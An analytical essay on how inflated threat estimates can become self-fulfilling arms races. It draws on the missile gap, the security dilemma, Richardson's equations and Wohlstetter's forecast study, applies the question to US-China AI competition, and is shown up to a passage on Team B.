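# Threat inflation and self-fulfilling arms-race beliefs, from the missile gap to AI

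## What it takes for a belief in an arms race to make itself true

In the late 1950s many Americans, inside and outside government, believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based rockets that can carry a nuclear weapon to another continent. They called the expected shortfall the missile gap. Photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually showed that the United States was ahead, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* recounts. By then the United States had sped up its own missile program. The Soviet Union later built a very large missile force, and historians still disagree about how much the American reaction contributed to that.

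The missile gap is the standard example of how a government that overrates a rival may arm to keep up and so provoke the buildup it feared. There are similar worries about artificial intelligence (AI), where American officials and companies speak of a race with China that will give the winner lasting dominance. Such talk might describe a race, help start one, or do both.

### Estimates, errors and exaggeration

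An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by government analysts, based on incomplete evidence, about what a rival has, will have or intends to do. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the US intelligence agencies' agreed view on a question, with dissents in footnotes.

In the 1950s the question was usually how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver, and by what means. Bombers came first. They take hours to reach another continent and can turn back on the way. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) makes the trip in about half an hour, and nobody at the time could stop one in flight. Early missiles carried one warhead, the part that explodes, and some later ones carried several, so which country is ahead can depend on whether you count missiles or warheads.

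It matters a great deal whether analysts are judging the present or the future. The missile gap was a forecast. People compared the American ICBM force as then planned with the force they expected the Soviet Union to build, and the CIA calls those expectations "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency helped make the forecasts, so its verdict is hardly neutral, but analysts can indeed be badly wrong without exaggerating if their evidence is misleading.

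Threat inflation means presenting a rival's capability or intention as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. Some scholars include a motive in the definition. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call it an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, objects that the many definitions in use mix up honest misjudgment, fear that spreads through a population by itself, and deliberate exaggeration to win an argument.

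It seems better to leave motive open, since outsiders can rarely establish it and exaggeration need not involve lying. A Cato Institute chapter describes someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, citing true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every statement is accurate, but the beginners still get a false idea of the danger because the speaker doesn't tell them how likely an avalanche is. The chapter concedes that prudent warning and inflation can be hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn.

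### Beliefs that make themselves true

The idea of a self-fulfilling belief comes from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour of its collapse and rush to withdraw their money. Merton also applied the idea to war. When the leaders of two nations think war is inevitable, they answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of arms grow, and their expectation of war helps to bring it about. A self-fulfilling belief is false or unsupported when people adopt it, but leads them to act in ways that make it true.

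Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes the process in three steps: X believes that Y is p, X therefore does b, and Y becomes p because of b. An ordinary correct belief can look identical from outside, since X may notice that Y is already p and act on it before Y shows that it is p. Biggs distinguishes the two by asking whether Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else. If so, the belief produced the outcome.

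The counterfactual is especially useful for forecasts. Suppose analysts predict that a rival will have 500 missiles in five years, but the rival's leaders have not yet decided how many to build. Calling the prediction false is awkward because the leaders have not made a decision that it could get wrong. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

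Biggs holds that people act on false beliefs all the time, but that doing so seldom makes the beliefs true. A self-fulfilling mechanism can make sense and still explain few of the cases people use to illustrate it. Even Merton's bank is a doubtful example. Runs in the United States did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. In the 1930s, including during the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived.

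### The four links

For an arms race, Biggs's last step combines two claims, that the rival reacted and that the reaction was large enough to make the belief true. A self-fulfilling belief in an arms race therefore needs four links.

1. The estimate of the rival is too high.
2. The estimate, and not something else, causes a buildup.
3. The rival responds to that buildup.
4. The response brings the rival to the level first feared, or beyond it.

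Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A government with an inflated estimate might order missiles that it wanted anyway, because an air force had lobbied for them or an election was near. The rival might expand its forces under a plan that its leaders settled before the buildup began. Or it might respond to the buildup, but with a much smaller force than forecast or with a different weapon. Forecasts also include a date, and a rival that reaches the forecast level a decade late has fulfilled the belief only loosely.

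A story made of plausible steps can easily be less plausible than any one of them. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70% is illustrative, since nobody has measured such a rate.

A false belief in an arms race can make itself true even if the rival doesn't share it. Biggs gives the example of police who charge a crowd because they believe it is violent. The charge changes the crowd's situation, so the crowd fights back without accepting that it was violent. Soviet leaders could likewise know exactly how few missiles they had and still feel obliged to respond to the American missiles, which were real.

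There are three main views of where, if anywhere, the chain usually breaks. The first is that fear of falling behind produces the race, because threat estimates lead one side to build up and its rival to respond. The second is that rivals arm for their own reasons and would have built much the same forces whatever the other side did. The third is that governments decide on buildups for domestic reasons and use threat estimates to justify them. The Cato Institute chapter takes this third view, describing estimates of danger as "more servants of policy preferences than their cause". The following sections test each link in turn, first on Cold War weapons and a Japanese computer project, then on AI.

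### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An alarming estimate can end in several ways, and critics of threat inflation do not always keep them apart.

| Outcome | Estimate too high? | Estimate caused a buildup? | Rival responded to it? | Rival reached the feared level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate, no effect | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrong estimate, wasted money | Yes | Yes | No, or too little to matter | No |
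| Self-fulfilling estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of its response |
| Correct warning | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, and would have anyway |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one row. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* pairs the missile gap with the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. In the missile gap, a 1961 NIE put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. In the bomb project, many of the scientists who pressed for the weapon feared that Germany would get there first. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, and Germany never came near the feared level, so the belief did not fulfil itself. The project, which took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, also gave Soviet spies something to steal and so helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner.

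The same article nonetheless defends the 1942 decision as right given the intelligence available at the time, and accepts that some mistaken sprints do no harm. It uses political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup that poorly matches a state's security environment. Whether a buildup was wise, whether the estimate behind it was accurate, and whether the rival followed are separate questions.

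The outcome alone is not enough to tell whether a warning was correct or fulfilled itself. In both cases the rival reaches the feared level, and those who gave the warning will, as Merton observed, cite events as proof that they were right all along. An accurate warning can also look like a false alarm, if a state heeds it and arms, and the rival then gives up. Merton called a prediction that changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true a "suicidal prophecy". Telling these cases apart requires evidence from before the buildup of what the rival had already planned, when its leaders decided, and what they told one another in private. A good deal of this evidence is now in the archives for the Cold War, but hardly any of it is public for AI.

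### Whether AI competition counts as an arms race

People can call almost any rivalry in technology an arms race. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 news and policy articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. Most of these descriptions were used to explain events. Among Americans who used them to press for change, people from the tech sector, the Senate and the Defense Department appeared most often. Such descriptions are still used, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's view that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins".

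Political scientists define an arms race more strictly, as abnormally fast growth in the arms or military spending of two or more states in response to one another. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied a version of the test that Michael Wallace set out in 1979. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, possibly as high as 20 or 25. The rivalry, not domestic forces, must drive the growth, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, though most look for growth above the normal rate.

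If domestic politics drove the American missile programme, Wallace's wording excludes it from an arms race by definition, however fast it grew. The history leaves open whether it was part of one.

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued that AI competition fails the test on two counts. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a tank, and not a weapon. Second, spending on it was too small. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI-related research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a budget above $700 billion. A share of one year's budget is not a growth rate, but the inference holds because doubling that sum would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. Scharre thought the situation was better described as a "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself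 make another less secure.

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Scharre repeated the argument with a figure of about 1 percent and said the contest was over adoption. He argued that a gap of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories means little if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI. Other researchers largely share his view of the "arms race" label. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race".

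The argument from spending has held up less well than the argument from the nature of the technology. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI work, together about 3.4 percent of the total. It lists a separate $53.6 billion for drones and related systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request was 42 percent larger than the current year's budget, and funding for one little-known office for autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. These categories do not exactly match the 2020 estimate, but growth on that scale would be far above Wallace's threshold.

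It is only a request, however, and the AI and drone money depends on a separate budget bill outside the annual appropriations. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators doubted such a bill would pass. The Pentagon had sought $350 billion in one-time funding through that bill. The appropriators' own bill moved nearly $69 billion of this, about a fifth, into the annual budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

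The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for the increase, along with munitions stocks that military operations in 2026 had shown to be too small. Growth with that many causes is weak evidence of a race with China. Wallace's test would also require abnormal growth on the Chinese side.

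Defence budgets may be the wrong measure for AI, because private companies make most of the investment in it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the leading companies are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. It adds that so many statistics are available that a selective choice of them can support any story about who is ahead. Two countries could spend abnormal sums on chips and data centres, each watching the other, while their military spending grew at the usual rate. Wallace would not call that an arms race, but a mistaken belief about a rival's computers could still make itself true through civilian programmes alone, because none of the four links requires a weapon.

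## The view that fear of falling behind produces the race

Two governments can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. John Herz, the political scientist who named the security dilemma in 1950, traced the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could keep the peace. States that fear attack have to protect themselves, but their precautions alarm other states, which then prepare for the worst. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield added that a government knows it means no harm and assumes its rival knows this too, so it mistakes the rival's precautions for hostility.

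The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbors, but states often cannot protect themselves without threatening other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy also threatened German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them but overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

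*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that seek only security drive each other into competition and worsen their relations. A spiral can therefore start without any misjudgment, though misjudgment makes it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be a sign of Soviet aggression. A government that thinks this way will treat its rival's response to its buildup as more evidence for the fear that led to the buildup.

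### How a forecast can decide the outcome

A simple game isolates the role of belief. Two states each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. The best result for each is that both hold back. Arming costs money and brings an advantage only if the other state holds back. The worst result is to hold back while the other arms. The illustrative numbers below give the value of each result to the state that is choosing.

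| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Jervis takes this ranking from Rousseau's "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run after a rabbit.

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will arm. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and arming is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is better only if 4 − 4p > 3 − p, which means p must be below one third.

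A state that puts the chance at 40 percent should therefore arm (2.6 against 2.4), although it thinks its rival will probably hold back. If both states make that forecast, both arm, and each can say afterwards that it was right to worry. If both had put the chance at 30 percent, both would have held back, and that forecast would have looked sensible too. These forecasts are "arbitrary" in Biggs's sense. One pessimistic state may even be enough to make both arm, because a rival that can watch it arm before choosing will arm as well, since 2 is better than 0.

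The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If that outcome were worth −7 instead of 0, a 10 percent chance of the rival arming would be enough to make the state arm. If it were worth 1.5, the state could hold back until the chance reached two thirds. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on this fear. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

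This argument assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. If a state valued arming alone at 5, it would do better to arm whatever it expected its rival to do. This is the "prisoner's dilemma", the other standard model of an arms race. Whether fear can produce a race therefore depends partly on what the rival wants, and Americans disagreed throughout the Cold War about what Soviet leaders wanted.

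Governments may also fail to notice that restraint is possible. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

### When the dilemma is severe

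Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, the first of which is whether attack is easier than defence. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar spent on defence, it can answer a large buildup with a smaller one, the rival can answer that with a still smaller one, and the exchange dies out. If attack has the advantage, responses do not shrink in this way. Wars are then also likely to be short, so a state cannot safely wait for clear evidence that its rival is arming.

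The second is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. If they look alike, a government that wants only to be safe may buy the same weapons as one that plans to attack, and a cautious rival will assume it plans to attack.

Leaders can also act on mistaken beliefs about military technology. Before 1914 most European decision makers thought that attackers had the advantage, and they adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another's. The war showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Those leaders may have counted their rivals' soldiers correctly and still feared them far more than they needed to.

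Nuclear missiles make the second condition hard to satisfy, because a missile built for retaliation can also be fired first. One way to ease the problem is to protect missiles from attack. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. A Soviet government whose missiles could survive a first strike would have less to fear from holding back. But, as Jervis points out, a rival that feels safer is also harder to coerce.

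### Action and reaction in the nuclear competition

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, advocated this view. In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September, he proposed what has become known as the action-reaction model, the claim that each side's buildup is mainly a response to the other's actual or expected buildup. He argued that any actual or realistically possible nuclear buildup by one side would "necessarily trigger reactions" from the other, whatever the two sides intended. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reproduces the main passage.

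McNamara's example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a defence meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Each country deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. An American system that protected cities would weaken Soviet retaliation, so it would look to Moscow like preparation for a first strike. According to the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to answer a heavy American ABM system with enough extra offensive weapons to cancel it out. He nevertheless announced a smaller system, directed against China, in the same speech. He also admitted in the speech that the American missile force had grown larger than it needed to be.

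McNamara had explained the dangers of missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Soviet leaders could behave as the theory predicted without accepting it, simply by responding to American weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* recounts that McNamara also hoped American restraint would lead the Soviet Union to hold back. That is a separate and more demanding claim, because in the game above a state that prefers to arm alone will build up whether its rival arms or holds back.

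The argument rests largely on the caution of military planners. McNamara told the San Francisco audience that the United States had to assume a "worst plausible case" when deciding how many weapons it needed. In December 1962 he had gone further in private, advising President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", because the estimates were uncertain and having too few weapons was an unacceptable risk.

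Worst-case planning can start a spiral without any inflated estimate. A government might think that its rival will probably build 200 missiles, but still arm against the 500 that the rival could build. It has not overestimated the likely number, but the rival sees the same buildup that an overestimate would have caused. If the rival then builds 500, the possibility that the planners prepared for has come true, even if nobody predicted it.

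George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked on defence science in government, in 1969 called the action-reaction phenomenon a major stimulant of the arms race, with reactions that were often "premature and/or exaggerated". He saw uncertainty as central to the problem. New weapons take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of its rival's plans may respond too late. If it moves early, it has to guess at those plans, and the rival then has to guess why it moved. Rathjens thought the two sides could not curb the race until they were less uncertain about each other's intentions and capabilities.

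Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, blamed the United States for setting much of the pace of the arms race. He attributed this partly to a "technological exuberance" that had overwhelmed the other considerations in national policy, a cause that has little to do with fear. In San Francisco, McNamara similarly conceded that there was a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons that work well. Both men therefore saw causes besides fear of the rival, and some of what they described belongs to the domestic explanation of arms buildups.

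*The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) names Rathjens and York among the early proponents of the action-reaction theory, which it says seriously misdescribes the Cold War. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already called the theory a "portentous tautology" in 1974. His complaint has some merit, because if a reaction can come before the action, be much larger than it, or answer something the other side never did, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. A more precise version would say how strongly each side reacts, and to what.

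### Richardson's equations

The best-known attempt at precision is older than nuclear weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the arms race model as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

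dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, X and Y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is X's reaction to Y's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the tendency of the expense of X's existing arms to discourage it from adding more. The constant g represents X's grievances, which would lead it to arm even if Y had no weapons. The terms lx, −by and h are the corresponding terms for Y.

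Arms levels stop changing when the three terms in each equation add up to zero. Suppose a and b are 1, k and l are 0.8, and g and h are 10. Then x = 0.8y + 10 and y = 0.8x + 10, and both levels settle at 50.

Now suppose that X consistently overestimates Y's arms by 25 percent, so at first it thinks Y has 62.5 when Y has 50. X reacts to 1.25y instead of y, so its equation becomes x = y + 10, while Y still sees X accurately. The two settle at 100 for X and 90 for Y. Y would have stayed at 50 if X had seen it accurately, but it ends up far above even the 62.5 that X wrongly feared, so all four links of a self-fulfilling belief hold.

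The result depends on how strong the reactions are, as the following cases show. X makes the same 25 percent error in each.

| Case | Y before the error | Y as X first sees it | Where Y settles | Where X settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reactions (k = l = 0.8) | 50 | 62.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Weaker reactions (k = l = 0.4) | 16.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Y does not react (k = 0.8, l = 0) | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 20 |

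With the weaker reactions, Y responds to X's mistake by only 5 percent and never reaches the level X feared. If Y does not react at all, the error only wastes money, because X settles at 20 when 18 would have been enough.

A large enough error prevents the two countries from settling at any positive level of arms. With the strong reactions, this happens if X overestimates Y by more than about 56 percent, and both then keep arming without limit. An equilibrium requires the product of the two reaction terms, kl, multiplied by X's overestimate, to be less than ab, and 0.64 × 1.5625 is exactly 1. If both countries overestimate each other, the errors multiply, and 25 percent on each side is enough to remove the equilibrium. Two governments that each plan cautiously against a worst plausible case could therefore produce a race that neither would have produced alone.

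The example assumes that X never discovers its mistake. If it does, both countries drift back to 50, so the damage depends on how long the error lasts. In the strong case, Y takes about four units of time to pass 62.5. One unit is the time a country with no rival and no grievances would take to shed about 63 percent of its arms. If X corrected its error after two units, Y would peak at about 57 and the fear would never come true. This matters for the missile gap, because photographs dispelled it within a few years. But real missiles last for decades, and governments seldom scrap them as soon as they learn that they had overrated the enemy.

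Richardson did not think leaders had to behave like this. He wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### What the statistical tests found

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations allow, and Richardson took this as support. But Smith notes that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that always wants more orders, or from two countries both responding to a third.

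Later researchers tried, with poor results, to estimate the reaction terms directly by testing whether one country's arms help explain changes in the other's. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms racers and found that in most pairs the two countries' spending was independent. Smith reports that most surveys of this research find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

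The superpowers' defence budgets were no easier to model. In 1977 RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US military, published *Defense budget interactions revisited*. The paper returned to a model of how the budgets of the United States, the Soviet Union and China affected one another, using new CIA figures for Soviet spending. RAND tried two statistical techniques, but neither gave estimates that could help to choose an American strategy. It concluded that the model's account of how budgets adjust might not describe the world very well.

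Some of this failure is probably due to the data. American researchers had no reliable Soviet budget and had to use intelligence estimates, which the CIA revised. Such errors tend to hide a real relationship. A country's spending last year is also a very strong predictor of its spending this year, which leaves little for its rival's spending to explain. And budgets don't measure the military strength that the money buys. If the Soviet Union had answered an American missile defence by moving money from tanks to missiles, that would have been a serious reaction, but its total budget might not have changed.

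Researchers can also choose whether to use budgets or warheads, which exchange rate to apply, and whether to assume a delay of one year or five. Smith warns that someone who tries enough versions can find one that confirms what they already believed. A failed test is just as hard to interpret, because either Richardson's idea or one of these choices could be wrong.

The statistics still count against the most confident versions of the view, such as McNamara's claim that a buildup on one side "necessarily" triggers a reaction on the other. If rivals regularly reacted as strongly as X and Y do in the first example, some trace of it should have appeared in more of the twelve pairs, since not all of them had data as poor as the Soviet case. The statistics do not rule out the weaker claim that governments sometimes react strongly to particular weapons. RAND suggested looking at specific areas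 of the military competition instead of whole budgets.

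## The view that rivals arm for reasons of their own

In his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Albert Wohlstetter concluded that the United States, at least, was not racing. He tested two beliefs common among proponents of the action-reaction model: that American officials habitually overestimated Soviet plans, and that American spending on strategic weapons was spiralling upwards.

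### Fifty-one forecasts

Every year the Secretary of Defense told Congress how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union was likely to have several years later. These forecasts included numbers and dates, so they could be proved wrong, and the Secretary used them to defend his budget. Wohlstetter collected all the long-range forecasts he could find from early 1962 to early 1972 and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed.

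The Secretary gave Congress 51 forecasts of Soviet deployments, each with a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the number that the Soviet Union deployed, and the midpoint exceeded it twice. The high figure reached it only nine times, and in the other 42 cases the Soviet Union deployed more than the high figure.

The ICBM forecasts were especially poor. From 1962 to 1969 their midpoints fell short by an average of 80 silos for each year ahead, and the shortfall tended to grow. Apart from the many silos they already knew the Soviet Union was building, the forecasters anticipated only about a third of the new silos that followed.

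Wohlstetter attributed this partly to embarrassment over the missile gap. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress that three forecasts from the gap years had been far too high, and asked it to bear this in mind. The forecast he was presenting, for 1967, turned out to be about 120 silos too low. Many officials also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, and that they would not try to catch up, since they knew the United States would respond. If Wohlstetter is right about this, belief in action and reaction helped make the forecasts wrong.

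He also argued that a government which overrates its rival need not overreact. He cited McNamara's case against a heavy missile defence, which looked more futile the larger the Soviet response McNamara expected. In Richardson's equations, the reaction term would then be negative. The argument works for a weapon that the rival can cheaply defeat, but less well for missiles meant for retaliation, since a government that expects a bigger attack has a reason to buy more of them.

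### Falling budgets

By most of Wohlstetter's measures, American strategic forces were shrinking while the race was supposedly under way.

| Measure of US strategic forces | Change |
|---|---|
| Annual spending, after inflation | Down 76 percent from fiscal year 1952 to 1976 |
| Total explosive yield | By 1972, 60 percent below its peak |
| Area the weapons could destroy | Down by almost half from 1960 to 1972 |
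| All warheads, including those for air and missile defence | Down by about a quarter from 1964 to 1972 |
| Offensive warheads only | Up by about half from 1958–60 to 1972 |

Spending in the late 1950s was still more than three times the 1976 level, so the fall does not depend on starting from 1952, a peak during the Korean War. Wohlstetter thought people missed the decline because they argued about each new weapon and paid no attention when the old ones went out of service. In 1956 the United States had nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers, with tankers and overseas bases to support them, and it later retired them all.

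The last row of the table is awkward for him, and he objected that a simple count treats very different weapons as equal, since the largest warheads had about a thousand times the yield of the smallest. But total yield can mislead too. If a country replaces one eight-megaton bomb with three one-megaton warheads, its total yield falls by more than half, but the area it could destroy falls by only a quarter, because area grows roughly with the two-thirds power of yield. The country can also now hit three separate targets instead of one, which would still have worried a Soviet planner with three missile silos to protect.

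Spending as a measure has a similar weakness. Missiles in silos cost less to run than bombers with crews and bases, so once the United States had bought its missiles, the budget could fall even though the force that worried Soviet leaders stayed in place. Wohlstetter's evidence that American spending was not spiralling upwards therefore does not show that the Soviet Union had nothing to react to.

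### The replies

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who both favoured arms control, replied that nobody believed the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter then quoted Stone's earlier statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". A tendency to overestimate would have been enough to feed an arms race, but only two of the 51 estimates had midpoints that were too high, which is too few to amount to a tendency.

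Michael Nacht's more technical reply, *The Delicate Balance of Error* (1975), compared the total number of missiles in each forecast with the total the Soviet Union later had, and found that the forecasts improved over the decade. Wohlstetter answered with an imaginary forecaster who expects ten new launchers every year while the rival builds 100. In the tenth year the rival already has 900, so the forecaster predicts 910. The true figure is 1,000, and the forecast looks 91 percent accurate although the forecaster has learned nothing. Wohlstetter's argument is stronger. Even if the forecasts did improve, they were still too low, so they would not have frightened anyone into a race.

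A stronger statistical objection is that the 51 forecasts were not independent, because the Secretary forecast the same few Soviet programmes repeatedly. An office that misjudged one buildup in 1963 was likely to misjudge it in 1964, so the record is better evidence about errors in that one decade than about how governments usually err.

The decade also began just after belief in the missile gap had collapsed, so Wohlstetter's critique leaves out the best-known candidate for a self-fulfilling estimate. In late 1957 Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs in 1960, but the Soviets had deployed only two by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Wohlstetter accepted that this was an overestimate, but pointed out that analysts had underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles by roughly the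 same number. That is a reasonable defence of the analysts' overall judgment, but those missiles threatened Europe, not the United States.

An essay in The New York Review of Books claimed that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the official "worst case". This is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's count for missiles and bombers in the 1960s. But his evidence does not refute the essay's other complaint, that officials treated the worst case as the probable one and demanded weapons to match.

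Low forecasts also don't show why the Soviet Union was arming. Soviet leaders might have been reacting to the American missiles of the early 1960s. If American analysts failed to foresee that reaction, their forecasts would have been too low, as Wohlstetter found. Showing that a rival arms for its own reasons requires examining how it makes its decisions.

### Five-year plans

In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Colin Gray, a strategist who admired Wohlstetter's work, argued that the Soviet defence establishment could not counter each American move because it had great inertia and followed the same five-year planning cycle as the rest of the economy. He allowed for two kinds of reaction. Big shifts in total American defence spending eventually affected Soviet spending, and Soviet forces adopted tactical countermeasures against particular American weapons. He thought the action-reaction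 model failed for the major programmes in between, which were the ones Americans argued about.

Gray's best example is Safeguard, the antiballistic missile system that President Nixon announced in March 1969. Opponents warned that the Soviet Union would respond by building forces able to overwhelm it. The Soviet Union did build such forces, even though a 1972 treaty had meanwhile all but ended Safeguard. Gray inferred from this that Soviet planners had wanted those missiles anyway, to attack American weapons.

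The Soviet Union began developing its main new missiles in 1969 and 1970, when it still had reason to expect an American missile defence, so it may have been reacting to that prospect. A programme that starts as a reaction can continue after the cause has gone, especially in a bureaucracy as slow as the one Gray describes.

Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, went further than Gray. He told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending did not respond to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". This is strong evidence that restraint alone would not bring restraint in return, but weaker evidence that the Soviet Union was not reacting at all. In Richardson's model, a country that is far behind keeps arming while its rival cuts, until it has closed enough of the gap.

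For a 2021 study at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, Trachtenberg and colleagues interviewed academics and former officials, including more than a dozen who had held senior posts under presidents of both parties. Many of the former officials cited Brown's remark. The study, which also drew on declassified documents, examined eight turning points in American nuclear policy, from the decision to forgo missile defences to the recent modernisation programme. It found no evidence that American restraint had led others to hold back.

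This method explains Washington's actions well but Moscow's much less well. The officials were American and knew Soviet decisions only from outside, and some had a stake in the answer. Richard Perle, for instance, was an assistant secretary of defense under President Reagan, whose nuclear buildup is one of the eight cases. The cases also start in the late 1960s, too late to test the missile gap.

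In some of the study's examples, the two countries did react to each other, but in unexpected ways. Perle argued that when McNamara froze the number of Minuteman ICBM silos at 1,000, he gave Soviet planners a fixed set of targets and so encouraged them to build. If that is true, American policy did influence the Soviet buildup, and the dispute is over which policy would have slowed it.

Two earlier works quoted in the study look more closely at the Soviet side. A 1995 work, whose researchers interviewed senior Soviet officers after the Cold War, concluded that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the number of its weapons was due more to its defence industry's need for steady production. An official Pentagon history from 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about both action-reaction cycles and relentless Soviet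 designs.

### Team B

Officials had been complaining about the NIEs on Soviet forces for years before Wohlstetter's article appeared. Giordana Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes a quarrel over the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. In 1969 the Pentagon insisted that the SS-9 carried, or soon would carry, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each strike a different target. MIRVs on the SS-9 would have strengthened the case for Safeguard. The CIA's director and the office that wrote the NIEs refused to agree.

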